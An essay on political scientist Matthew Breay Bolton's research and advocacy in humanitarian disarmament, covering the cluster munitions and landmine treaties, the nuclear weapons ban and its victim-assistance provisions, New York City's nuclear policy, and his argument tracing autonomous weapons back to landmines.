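# Matthew Breay Bolton on humanitarian disarmament and killer robots

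## Bolton's career, humanitarian disarmament and the cluster munitions ban

Matthew Breay Bolton is a political scientist at Pace University in New York who studies how governments come to ban or restrict weapons and has worked in several campaigns for such bans. In the early 2000s Bolton was an aid worker in Bosnia and northern Iraq. Bolton completed a doctorate in government at the London School of Economics in 2009 on foreign aid for mine clearance, then wrote a book on the same subject covering Afghanistan, Bosnia and Sudan. Pace University's profile *Matthew Bolton* lists Bolton as professor and co-director of the university's International Disarmament Institute.

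Bolton has been membership secretary of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars. According to ICRAC, he has also advised Control Arms, which pressed for the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, and Article 36, a British group that works to limit the harm weapons do. In 2014 he also began doing advocacy at the UN for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the Nobel Peace Prize three years later.

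The Parliament of the World's Religions, in *Dr. Matthew Bolton*, calls Bolton a "participant observer" of disarmament talks, meaning a researcher who takes part in the events they study. Much of the bargaining over a treaty happens in corridors and in drafts that never reach the official record, and someone who was there can report it. But Bolton also has a stake in finding that campaigns work, and the people best placed to contradict the account are often colleagues. For example, Bolton wrote a 2010 article on the cluster munitions ban with Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the campaign for the ban and, on leaving, called the job "the most enriching endeavour I have ever undertaken" (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2011). What the two write about the campaigners' contribution is therefore partly testimony about their own side and needs outside confirmation.

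### What humanitarian disarmament means

Bolton, Njeri and Benjamin-Britton (2020), in *Global Activism and Humanitarian Disarmament*, start from the observation that people have often chosen to prohibit or limit particular weapons, for reasons of security, honour, ethics or humanitarianism. Many scholars of international relations have instead regarded disarmament as naive, because they think states arm out of fear of one another and will not stop while the fear lasts. Bolton and his co-authors apply the term "humanitarian disarmament" to the recent work of a loose coalition of small and medium-sized states, humanitarian agencies and advocacy groups, which has obtained treaties banning landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017), and another restricting the arms trade. Each treaty aims to reduce the harm that weapons do to people and the environment.

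Humanitarian disarmament differs from arms control between great powers, such as the American and Soviet treaties of the 1970s. Those treaties capped the missiles each side could hold so that neither would gain from striking first. The two powers negotiated them as owners of the weapons and judged success by the stability of the balance between them. Advocates of humanitarian disarmament start from the injuries a weapon causes and ask whether any use of it is acceptable. States that never owned the weapon have a say, as do survivors and aid agencies. Humanitarian disarmament treaties also contain positive obligations, which are duties to address harm already done, for instance by clearing land or providing victim assistance in the form of medical care, rehabilitation and social and economic support. A state can join whether or not its rivals do, which makes the treaties quick to conclude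 but is also what critics object to most.

Some contributors to the volume worry that humanitarian disarmament is piecemeal and "depoliticizing," because a campaign that treats one weapon at a time as a humanitarian problem may leave military budgets, and the wars themselves, out of the discussion. In *The Relationship between Humanitarian Disarmament and General and Complete Disarmament*, a chapter of the same book, Plesch and Miletic (2019) propose joining humanitarian disarmament to general and complete disarmament, the old UN goal of reducing national forces to what internal order requires. They argue that this goal and the single-weapon campaigns could reinforce each other.

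### The CCW and its consensus rule

Governments already had a forum for weapons of this kind, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This UN treaty opened for signature in 1981 and has separate protocols on arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. Its members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision, including those that make and use the weapon under discussion.

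The CCW is also where states now discuss autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which, once activated, select and attack targets based on sensor data without further human action. Landmines also strike victims whom no person has chosen, a similarity Bolton develops in *Political Minefields*. Campaigners want a treaty that requires meaningful human control, meaning that a person understands and decides on each use of force well enough to be responsible for it. In *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic accuses Russia of abusing the consensus rule to block progress towards such a treaty. The consensus rule also hindered action against cluster munitions in the 2000s, and the way opponents of those weapons got around it is the model for much of Bolton's later work.

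### From deadlock in Geneva to a treaty in Dublin

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some submunitions don't explode on landing and stay in the ground until a farmer, child or returning refugee disturbs them.

Campaigners first took the problem to the CCW, where Human Rights Watch distributed a memo in December 1999 calling for a global moratorium on use. Detailed reports followed on civilian harm from American cluster munitions in Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, and from Israeli ones in southern Lebanon in 2006, as the Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) recounts. Human Rights Watch and 84 other groups had launched the coalition in November 2003. At first it asked only for a halt to use until governments had resolved the humanitarian problems, and it called for a complete ban later.

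Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Norway were among the states that pushed for a protocol on cluster munitions within the CCW. Arms Control Today, the magazine of a Washington research group, reported that the United States and Russia, among others, repeatedly blocked negotiations. Cluster munitions were then used on a large scale in the war in Lebanon in July and August 2006. At the CCW's review conference that November, around 30 countries called for action on the weapon's humanitarian effects, according to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, but the conference did not agree to negotiate. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a separate process open to any willing state, and its first meeting took place in Oslo in February 2007.

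Some states sympathetic to the cause did not approve. Poland said that it wanted to reduce the harm, but through the CCW, and Japan and Romania gave similar explanations. But the CCW made little progress. In June 2007 Disarmament Insight (2007), a blog that followed the Geneva talks, reported that Russia, China, Pakistan and Cuba, the traditional opponents of any negotiation, had not changed their positions. The expert meeting's recommendation was so hedged that it did not clearly propose negotiations. By November Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Korea and the United States were saying that they could not support a mandate aimed explicitly at a prohibition, or one with a deadline. Human Rights Watch's *CCW only Oslo Process can deliver cluster bomb ban* (2007) quoted the organization's arms director, Steve Goose, who described the CCW as a place for "aim low, go slow" nations. Goose was promoting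 the rival Oslo Process, but the independent accounts of the deadlock agree on the essentials.

The Oslo Process moved much faster. States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008, 94 of them signed it that December, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010.

### Bolton and Nash on why it worked

Bolton and Nash (2010), in *The Role of Middle Power-NGO Coalitions in Global Policy*, treat these events as an example of a wider pattern in which medium-sized wealthy states, or "middle powers", join with international networks of non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Each partner does what the other cannot. The states represent the coalition's interests in negotiations, give diplomatic support and supply donor funding; in this case Norway, New Zealand and Ireland also hosted conferences. The NGOs gather research on the ground, provide technical expertise, lobby governments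 and win publicity. For example, a foreign ministry would find it awkward to publish a report on an ally's bombing, but Human Rights Watch could publish one and Norway could then cite it.

Such a coalition has little military or economic power to coerce anyone. Bolton and Nash conclude that it is more likely to succeed when it reframes the debate, gathers and publicises credible data, shifts the burden of proof, and uses persuasion in private and through the media.

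The burden of proof is the least obvious of these conditions. Under the existing laws of war, a critic had to show that a particular attack, or a particular model of weapon, was unlawful. The convention's drafters instead banned a broad class of weapons, munitions that release explosive submunitions of under 20 kilograms each. They then exempted weapons that meet all of these criteria: fewer than ten submunitions, each heavier than four kilograms, each able to detect and engage a single target, and each with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. A government that wanted to keep a weapon therefore had to show that it qualified for an exemption. Moyes, then policy and research director of the NGO Landmine Action, explained this shift in a scholarly article with a co-author. *Unacceptable Harm*, a book-length history of the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute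 (UNIDIR), also traces it.

Bolton and Nash add that the partners should have links at every level, from officials to parliamentarians and ministers. They argue that NGOs contribute most when they present a united front, when they keep some independence from donors, and when people harmed by the weapon lead the campaign. That independence is hard to reconcile with the division of labour, because the governments that fund a campaign are often the ones it must push to go further.

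Research from outside the campaign supports the point about reframing. Petrova (2018), a political scientist in Barcelona who studied the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, argues that NGOs moved questions about the use of force out of the closed circle of commanders and arms control diplomats and into public debate, and shifted the focus from the security of states to the security of people. This is good support for the mechanism, but it leaves open how much the mechanism mattered compared with other causes. Bolton and Nash studied a single, successful campaign, so their case cannot separate the coalition's influence from the effect of the war in Lebanon. Compromise also played a part. The final text lets members take part in military operations with allies that still use cluster munitions, a concession to governments that worried about fighting alongside the United States.

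In November 2011 the CCW considered its own, weaker text on cluster munitions, which would have allowed many of them to remain in service. Small and medium-sized states refused it, and under the consensus rule their refusal was enough to block it. They already had a treaty of their own, so they could let the Geneva talks fail. Nash (2011), in *We are all Costa Ricans today*, celebrated the refusal as a case of the "big boys" not getting their way.

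### The states outside

Against all this stands a simple objection: the treaties bind states that would rarely have used the weapon, and leave out those that do. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* describes the convention as the creation of a "breakaway group", and The Broker's *Bottom up arms control* reports the accusation that coalitions of the willing undermine multilateralism. (The Broker, a Dutch magazine on development, disagrees, and points out that the landmine treaty began with a few like-minded countries and grew to 155 members.)

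The figures give the objection a good deal of support. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, according to Mines Action Canada's (2026) summary of the campaign's annual monitoring report. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used the weapon in the period under review, and none belongs to the convention. The 18 countries that still produce cluster munitions, or reserve the right to, are also outside the convention. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. These counts come from campaigners, but an official paper for the convention's review conference also acknowledges slower accessions and continued use by non-members (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

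The same report finds no confirmed use, production or transfer of cluster munitions by any member since it joined. This could mean that members are obeying the convention, or that only states with no need of the weapon joined. The records on stockpiles and production count against the second explanation, at least in part. 42 members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions, and UN News (2025) reports that 18 countries have stopped making them, all of which except Argentina are now members. The convention seems to have changed the conduct of states that had some use for cluster munitions but did not expect a war. It is less clear whether the convention can restrain a state that does expect one, and events in Europe have since tested this.

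### The European withdrawals

On 6 March 2025, six months after giving notice, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. At least 47 countries condemned the decision, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025).

Five states then left the landmine treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. In March 2025 ministers from the Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland's prime minister said much the same in April. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The withdrawals took effect six months later, on 27 December 2025 for the Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine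 Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, and adds that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce new mines.

Ukraine could not do the same, because the treaty does not let a state at war withdraw. In July 2025 Kyiv announced instead that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members replied at their December meeting that the treaty does not allow suspension. The rule against wartime withdrawal is meant to hold states to the ban when they are most tempted to break it, but it also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to withdraw before a war starts.

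States outside the landmine treaty have also changed their policies. The United States never joined, but for years it acted in some respects like a member, producing no new landmines and using them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Campaigners could reasonably claim this as evidence that a ban influences states that reject it. But the Biden administration sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and on 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the restrictive 2022 policy, allowing American commanders to use mines without geographic limit.

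The treaty has survived the exits, before which it had 166 members. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026 and brought the membership back up to 162, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026). Its accession does not restore the treaty's coverage along the border with Russia.

### Bolton's reply

Bolton responded to the five governments in 2025, while they were still preparing to leave the treaty. His article, *Withdrawing from Mine Ban Treaty Would Be a Self-Inflicted Strategic Defeat*, appeared in the online magazine Inkstick and is mostly about military usefulness.

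First, Bolton argues that long barrier minefields do not stop armies. Soviet minefields failed to contain the Afghan rebellion, Iraqi ones barely slowed the American invasion of 2003, and a Russian army willing to accept very heavy losses would lose only a little time. Mines also do nothing against attack from the air or the sea. Second, the people who step on them would be Estonians, Latvians, Lithuanians, Poles and Finns, possibly for generations; mines from the Second World War still kill civilians in North Africa. Third, Bolton concedes that mines arguably work for one task, the targeted ambush, but soldiers can lawfully use charges fired by command instead, because the treaty bans only mines that the victim sets off. Bolton also notes that four months earlier all five governments had joined a European Union statement calling any use of anti-personnel mines "completely unacceptable".

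*Why states should remain in the anti personnel mine ban convention*, from the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, supports the military argument. It observes that minefields have in several cases pinned down the defender, and that delay which the defender cannot exploit "is not a military success". That qualification matters because the case for mines has always rested on delaying attackers while they are under fire. Bolton's examples are weak on this point because the Afghan rebels had no front line to breach and Iraq's army in 2003 was in no state to defend its minefields. In the summer of 2023, dense Russian minefields covered by artillery and drones badly slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive. This shows that Bolton's first claim is too sweeping, but not that an army needs the banned mines, since many of the Russian mines were anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty permits.

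The substitute, a charge that fires on command, also has a drawback. It needs a soldier to watch and decide, whereas mines appeal on a long border partly because they don't need one. The claim about civilians is the firmest of the three, and the withdrawing governments have not really contested it but hold that invasion would be worse. Finland, for one, says it will keep observing the laws of war and supporting mine clearance abroad.

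### The outlook in 2026

Bolton returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Disarmament in an Age of Militarism* (Cooper, Bolton and colleagues, 2026), which he edited with six others. The book presents disarmament as a longstanding feature of the international system that people often dismiss as utopian and that scholars have neglected. It re-examines both the concept and the practice, and its editors see opportunities as well as pressing challenges. Their outlook is less confident than Bolton and Nash's was in 2010, when they described coalitions of middle powers and NGOs as increasingly influential.

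Campaigners say their work has become harder. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic interviewed fourteen of them for its May 2026 guide, which lists stricter visa rules, fewer passes to UN meetings and a fall of more than 30 per cent in global humanitarian funding between 2024 and 2025. The cuts directly affect the field research that Bolton and Nash considered the NGOs' main contribution. The clinic also warns that humanitarian arguments alone may not persuade governments, and advises campaigners to connect the treaties to national security, as Bolton had done in Inkstick.

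## The nuclear weapons ban and New York City

On 7 July 2017, 122 governments voted at the UN in New York to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Netherlands voted against, Singapore abstained, and no nuclear-armed state took part. The talks followed the rules of the UN General Assembly, which allow decisions by vote, so no state had the veto it would have had in the CCW.

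ICAN, whose UN advocacy Bolton had joined three years earlier, led the campaign for the treaty. It faced a harder problem than the campaign against cluster munitions. Some states with cluster munitions had been willing to give them up, but no nuclear-armed state would sign the TPNW, so the ban would not directly remove any warheads. Bolton tries to explain in much of his writing on the treaty what a ban can achieve without those states.

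### Changing what counts as serious

Bolton and Minor (2016), in *The Discursive Turn Arrives in Turtle Bay*, argue that ICAN deliberately borrowed its strategy from critical theories of international relations. (Elizabeth Minor worked for Article 36, and Turtle Bay is the Manhattan neighborhood around the UN headquarters.) According to these theories, power lies partly in language. Officials share a sense of which statements sound expert and which sound naive, and this limits what a government can propose. In a well-known 1987 study that Bolton cites elsewhere, Carol Cohn found that American nuclear strategists had a rich vocabulary for warheads and targets, but anyone who spoke of peace sounded like a soft-headed activist. A campaign that changes which statements count as serious can therefore change what states are able to do, even if it cannot coerce them.

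The idea that some countries are "safe hands" for nuclear weapons is an example of this. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers, which promised in return to pursue disarmament. Diplomats then worried mainly about who might get the bomb next. They could call a North Korean weapon a danger to the world, but saying the same about a British one sounded unserious. ICAN's campaigners replied that no hands are safe, and pointed to past accidents and close calls. If the danger comes from the weapon itself, countries without nuclear weapons have good reason to discuss it, because fallout crosses borders. Governments held three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna, where scientists, aid agencies and survivors gave evidence. Most states came to favour a prohibition, which they could negotiate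 without the nuclear-armed states.

Bolton, Minor and Beatrice Fihn, then ICAN's director, described the campaign for a wider audience in Just Security's *How We Persuaded 122 Countries to Ban Nuclear Weapons* (2017). They call the strategy "primarily a discursive one", meant to change the image of nuclear weapons from status symbols to outdated and dangerous machines. They also describe a great deal of ordinary lobbying. Campaigners cold-called politicians, looked up which country was next on the UN speakers' list and offered it talking points, and relied on friendships from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns.

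It is hard to tell from this how much the change of language achieved by itself. Gibbons (2018), in *The humanitarian turn in nuclear disarmament*, identifies six factors behind the treaty's adoption, including reframing, a small group of committed diplomats and an influx of new coalition members. Bolton and Minor worry that the theory may have lost some of its force when campaigners brought it to the UN. Campaigners took the parts they needed from a broad critique of how states think about security and used them to argue for one treaty.

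### Purity, danger and the nuclear taboo

Bolton developed the argument in a 2018 essay for the website E-International Relations, drawing on the anthropologist Mary Douglas. In *Purity and Danger* (1966), Douglas argued that nothing is dirty in itself and that dirt is "matter out of place." Shoes, for example, are fine on the floor but dirty on the dinner table. In her view, people protect their categories by treating whatever does not fit as contaminating, though they can also use ritual to find a place for it.

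According to Bolton, nuclear weapons are out of place in the laws of war because states use those laws to present their own violence as restrained, and these weapons destroy whole cities. This helps explain the nuclear taboo, the widespread sense that nobody may use them. The NPT recognised five states as owners of nuclear weapons on the condition that they worked towards disarmament. In Bolton's view, fear of the weapons then shifted to other people. Survivors of bombings and tests came to seem contaminated, and officials let them into meetings mainly as objects of pity. "Rogue" states and terrorists became the image of nuclear evil, which drew attention away from the large existing arsenals.

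ICAN tried to turn the stigma back on the weapons and their defenders. It brought survivors into the talks as people with views on policy. Its activists called countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection "weasels", so often that Bolton heard diplomats from those countries use the word about themselves. The newcomers alarmed some officials. In 2015 a Belarusian delegate warned that more access for campaigners could lead to topless women throwing bottles of mayonnaise from the public gallery.

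Bolton acknowledges that he cannot be a neutral observer of ICAN, and much of the essay's evidence consists of remarks heard in meetings. Douglas's theory implies that no weapon is evil by nature, but ICAN tells the public that nuclear weapons are. Bolton answers that campaigners should admit they are building a stigma. He worries that people who treat the bomb as a supreme evil can easily transfer that feeling to an enemy, and then support blanket sanctions or an invasion. This concern is reasonable after Iraq, but a taboo may well be weaker when everyone can see who made it and why. Calling diplomats weasels also moves the stigma onto people, which is what Bolton warns against.

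It is also unclear how strong the taboo was to begin with. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013), a survey experiment on Americans, found only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and people's answers depended largely on whether the weapon would be militarily useful. The survey predates the treaty and measured public opinion rather than the views of officials. Still, it suggests that campaigners had less of a taboo to build on in the United States, the country with the most to give up, than the essay implies.

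### *Imagining Disarmament*

In *Imagining Disarmament, Enchanting International Relations*, Bolton (2019) extends this interest in language to stories and symbols. He argues that small states and advocacy groups can use them to influence security policy, and that scholars who rely on measurement alone will miss this. He calls for a "re-enchantment" of the discipline, meaning more attention to emotion, ritual and myth. Each of the four chapters pairs a campaign with a work of literature. One is about Shahrazade, who in the *1001 Nights* marries a king who has been killing his brides, and survives by telling him a story each night and leaving it unfinished. Bolton compares her to humanitarian advocates, who cannot use force against violent people and must moderate their behaviour by talking. The comparison fits the private persuasion that Bolton and Nash described in the cluster munitions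 campaign better than it fits the TPNW, because Shahrazade had the king's attention every night and the nuclear powers did not come to the talks.

Noda (2020), in *Imagining disarmament, enchanting International Relations*, reviewed the book for the journal International Affairs. Noda expected it to divide readers depending on what they count as knowledge. Some would find it daring and necessary, and others "ludicrous, fictional and far-fetched at best". Noda was sympathetic and thought the book, which also draws on Bolton's fieldwork and campaigning experience, strengthened the case that the "closed club" of arms control is open to a wide range of actors. Literary parallels can't show how often outsiders succeed, though they can make that idea vivid.

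### How help for survivors entered the treaty

Bolton's most concrete contribution to the TPNW concerned its positive obligations. He argued for them during the first round of talks, in March 2017, in the International Disarmament Institute's *The Case for Positive Obligations in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2017). He wanted the ban to build on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. He called for remedial measures such as victim assistance and environmental clean-up, duties to promote the treaty and teach people about disarmament, and international cooperation to share the burden. He insisted that these duties belong in the operative articles, because putting them only in the preamble would be a step back from earlier treaties. In May, the conference accepted a longer report from his institute as an official working paper.

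The institute, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Article 36 and Mines Action Canada worked together and were known within ICAN as the "pos obs team". The early drafts of the treaty disappointed the team. A June draft required a state to help victims only if it was "in a position to do so". The Conflict and Environment Observatory, a British group, pointed out in *Whose responsibility is it anyway* that the draft gave the state no duty regarding contaminated land, only a right to request and receive help.

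Bolton reviewed Acheson's (2017) report from the talks, *Dealing with the realities of nuclear violence*, before publication. It describes how the text began to change. Brazil, Ireland, Ghana, the Holy See, Mozambique and the Philippines pressed to delete the qualifying phrase on victims. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that states take "necessary and appropriate measures" towards clean-up, and those words are in the final treaty. When diplomats shut NGOs out of a key session, the team moved to a café in the UN basement, where friendly delegates sent them news and they sent back suggested wording (*Banning Nuclear Weapons*, International Human Rights Clinic, Harvard Law School, 2021).

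Article 6 of the treaty requires each member to assist people under its jurisdiction who have been harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. This help must take account of age and gender and include medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support and social and economic inclusion. The member must also take steps towards cleaning up contaminated areas under its control. Under Article 7, other members "in a position to do so" must give technical, material and financial help. A member that has itself used or tested nuclear weapons has "a responsibility to provide adequate assistance" to affected members.

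The main duty thus falls on the country where the victims live, whoever exploded the bomb. Kazakhstan carries it for Soviet tests and Kiribati for British and American ones. Hood (2023), in *You were bombed and now you have to pay for it*, considers this unjust. Egypt, Algeria, Indonesia and many other countries of the global South wanted the states that had used or tested the weapons to bear the main responsibility. Nigeria's delegate said that states "should not be made to pay for what they never solicited". Switzerland, Sweden, New Zealand, ICAN, Mines Action Canada and Bonnie Docherty of the Harvard clinic took the opposite view. Two days before the vote, several delegations believed they had secured wording that called the testing states' responsibility "primary" or "fundamental", but the text returned to the full conference mentioned only "a responsibility".

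The campaigners argued on practical grounds that victims could not wait for the testing states to accept blame, since none of those states was taking part in the negotiations. Kazakhstan, for example, had ordered medical help and compensation soon after independence in 1991, without waiting for Russia to pay. Hood replies that the testing states have far larger budgets and often hold the scientific data needed to identify the damage. She also doubts the value of the help promised in Article 7, since members can decide for themselves whether they are in a position to give it.

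Hood makes the better argument about fairness. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so a stronger clause would not have made any of them pay. It would have put on record who caused the harm, and it might have given poor countries thinking of joining less reason to fear the cost. The Harvard clinic and Hood agree that the campaigners got most of what they wanted on this point, but disagree about whether they should have wanted it.

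### Justice or charity

Bolton later examined who counts as a victim. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1980, and the weather carried the fallout far beyond the test sites. In *Human Rights Fallout of Nuclear Detonations*, Bolton (2022) criticises the "threshold thinking" that testing states used to play down the consequences. These states claimed that fallout stayed within set zones and that exposure below a certain dose did not matter. An aid programme based on this reasoning helps only people above the threshold. France, for instance, can refuse compensation to a claimant whose dose was below one millisievert a year.

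Bolton objects that people downwind face psychological, social and cultural harm as well as continuing risks from radiation. Their dose is often uncertain, because few islanders or herders carried a measuring device, and a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other cancer. These are good reasons not to make survivors prove their dose. But a programme with limited money still needs a way to decide whom to help, and a rule based on where people lived would also exclude those who lived just outside the boundary.

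Campaigners have since taken up the argument. IPPNW (2026), the physicians' organisation that founded ICAN, lists threshold thinking and "Reference Man" among the political choices that determine who qualifies as a victim. "Reference Man" is the practice of calculating radiation risk for an adult man, although women and girls are more vulnerable. IPPNW also finds that under international law, individual victims have no court to turn to and no binding means of enforcement.

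That finding bears on a chapter Bolton published in 2024 with Emily Welty, a colleague at Pace University, on whether survivors get justice or charity. *Victim Assistance in the Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty* (2017), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and Article 36, described victim assistance as a matter of human rights "rather than being a type of charity". But a right needs someone with a duty to meet it. The TPNW gives that duty mainly to governments that did not cause the harm, and leaves the rest to donors who judge their own ability to pay. For a survivor whose government has little money, assistance may differ little from charity in practice.

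At the treaty's first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, governments agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Members had been discussing an outline of the fund before the conference. Bolton and others are now pressing for similar victim assistance in a treaty on killer robots, which would again raise the question of who pays.

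### The nuclear-armed states

The treaty entered into force in January 2021, and its membership has grown steadily. By September 2026 it had 75 full members and 25 further signatories, according to Kawasaki (2026), a Japanese disarmament campaigner. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that 101 countries had joined or begun to join by the start of the review conference. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them, nor are NATO members, Japan, South Korea or Australia. No member of the TPNW has a stockpile to destroy, so the objection that a ban binds only those who would never have used the weapon is stronger here than it was for cluster munitions.

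Bolton replies that the treaty is meant to work by making nuclear weapons shameful, and so harder to own and defend, rather than by inspection and enforcement. This is difficult to test, because stigma could take decades to have an effect and the treaty's supporters can always ask for more time. So far stigma has had no visible effect on arsenals. In its declaration, the review conference attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" but also expressed alarm at growing reliance on deterrence and the modernisation of arsenals (Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026)). Traditional arms control has hardly done better, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

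There is some evidence that the language has spread. The nuclear powers also belong to the NPT, whose members held their own review in 2026. IPS (2026), a news agency, reported that the draft outcome referred for the first time to the humanitarian and environmental effects of nuclear testing. A late version also kept a mention of the TPNW. But negotiators had by then removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, no first use and the expansion of arsenals, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Nuclear-armed states seem willing to tolerate the campaign's account of past harm as long as it does not limit their present forces.

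### New York City

Campaigners have also sought influence within nuclear-armed states, below the national level. The TPNW forbids its members to help anyone make nuclear weapons. ICAN takes this to cover financing, and asks cities and investors in countries outside the treaty to act in the same spirit. Bolton has worked on this in New York, which has a long nuclear history. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, took its name from its early offices there. About a million people rallied in the city against nuclear arms in June 1982, and in 1983 the City Council declared New York a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Bolton reviewed the city's nuclear policy in a 2019 report, while campaigners were asking the Council to take up the subject again.

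In December 2021 the Council passed a resolution that reaffirmed the nuclear-free zone, urged the federal government to support the TPNW and called on the city's comptroller to have the public pension funds sell their shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. Campaigners put those holdings at roughly half a billion dollars, out of a total of more than $200 billion in the funds. The same month, the Council also passed a law creating an advisory committee on nuclear disarmament, which Bolton joined in 2023.

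The law required the city to set up the committee, whereas the resolution only made requests. The comptroller advises the city's five pension funds, but each fund's trustees decide what to sell and must put pensioners' interests first. Divestment is possible in principle, since three of the funds voted in 2021 to drop fossil fuel companies. It would probably have little effect on the weapons, because other investors can buy the shares and the manufacturers' main customer is the federal government. The committee is the more certain result, but it can only advise the city, which has no say over the American arsenal.

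## From landmines to killer robots: Bolton's argument against automated killing

Bolton came to autonomous weapons from his work on landmines. He sees killer robots as the latest in a long line of devices that kill without anyone choosing the victim. As early as November 2013, when CCW members were deciding whether to discuss the subject, Bolton (2013) objected in written recommendations for ICRAC that a mandate covering only "emerging technologies" might discourage governments from looking at "existing precursor autonomous systems" that already raised humanitarian questions.

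Dunley, a historian outside the campaign, also traces autonomous weapons back to mines. In *Mines*, he calls naval mines the original autonomous weapons because ships set them off by striking them, with no person taking part. Russia and Japan laid them on a large scale in their war of 1904–5. The mines sank many warships but also neutral merchant ships, and some broke loose and drifted down the Chinese coast. China, which had been neutral, reported at the 1907 Hague peace conference that the mines had killed between 500 and 600 of its civilians.

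### From minefields to minespace

Bolton examines this history in "From Minefields to Minespace", a 2015 article in the journal Political Geography. It presents what he calls an "archeology" of autonomous killing in US Army field manuals on landmines, booby traps and improvised bombs. The term comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who read old documents for what people of the time took for granted. Field manuals suit this method well because they specify what counts as a mine, where to put it and who must record it, which also shows how an army divides up responsibility for the deaths that follow.

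A minefield, the first term in the title, has a clear boundary. Engineers in the Second World War commonly laid mines in rows and marked them on a map, so somebody knew where the danger stopped. Later, aircraft and artillery could scatter mines over unsurveyed ground, and in Iraq after 2003 American soldiers faced homemade bombs that might lie beside any road. "Minespace" suggests this kind of danger, spread through a whole region without a clear boundary. A drone that hunts for targets over a wide area would have a similar effect on the people below.

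Manuals are better evidence of what an army taught than of what its soldiers did. These also come from a single rich army that could afford to replace soldiers with equipment.

### *Political Minefields*

Bolton's 2020 book *Political Minefields* tells the history through places. It opens with deminers setting off a mine in Bosnia and goes on to Afghanistan, Cambodia, Laos, Sudan and South Sudan, according to Abramson and Bugos (2020) in *November 2020 Books of Note*. It also draws on Bolton's time in mined areas of Iraq. In an interview with Pace University, Bolton called the book's subject "explosive traps", among which he includes landmines, booby traps, unexploded ordnance, improvised bombs, automated bombing systems and killer robots. This category is very broad, since it covers both unexploded bombs, which are usually weapons that somebody aimed and that failed, and mines, which work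 as designed when they kill a passer-by.

The link between mines and robots is a sensor system that the United States used in Laos during the Vietnam War. American forces dropped sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle supply route that crossed the country. The sensors picked up signs of movement, such as sound and vibration, and sent them to a computer centre in Thailand, which directed bombers to the spot. People still sent the aircraft, but they acted on a pattern of signals without seeing who had made it. In a summary of the book for ICRAC, Bolton quotes the American commander William Westmoreland, who wanted to "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine campaign, writes in the foreword that the designers of killer robots are making "mines that actively seek out their targets".

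The title also refers to politics. Bolton (2020) treats the mines in the ground as the product of "political minefields", which also let them persist. A frightened government decides to lay mines, and later governments and donors decide how much to spend on removing them. In Laos, for example, farmers still risk setting off bomblets when they plough, though the bombing ended in 1973. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian mine survivor whom Bolton interviewed, told diplomats in Geneva in 1996 to remove the "landmines of their hearts", which had left them "trapped by fear and mistrust".

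Every weapon is where it is because of political choices, so this part of the argument does not by itself count against automated weapons. The stronger point against mines is that they keep killing after the people who laid them have made peace.

Bolton also argues that automated warfare never delivers the easy victory its planners expect, much as he later argued against new minefields along the Russian border. In his summary, he says that Allied troops "just marched through" the German minefields at El Alamein in 1942, accepting the casualties. This is too strong, because those minefields helped hold up British tanks for days. In *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, the Red Cross specialists Tollefsen and Evans argue more carefully that technology has made anti-personnel mines much less relevant in war.

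### Protection and the Peloponnesian War

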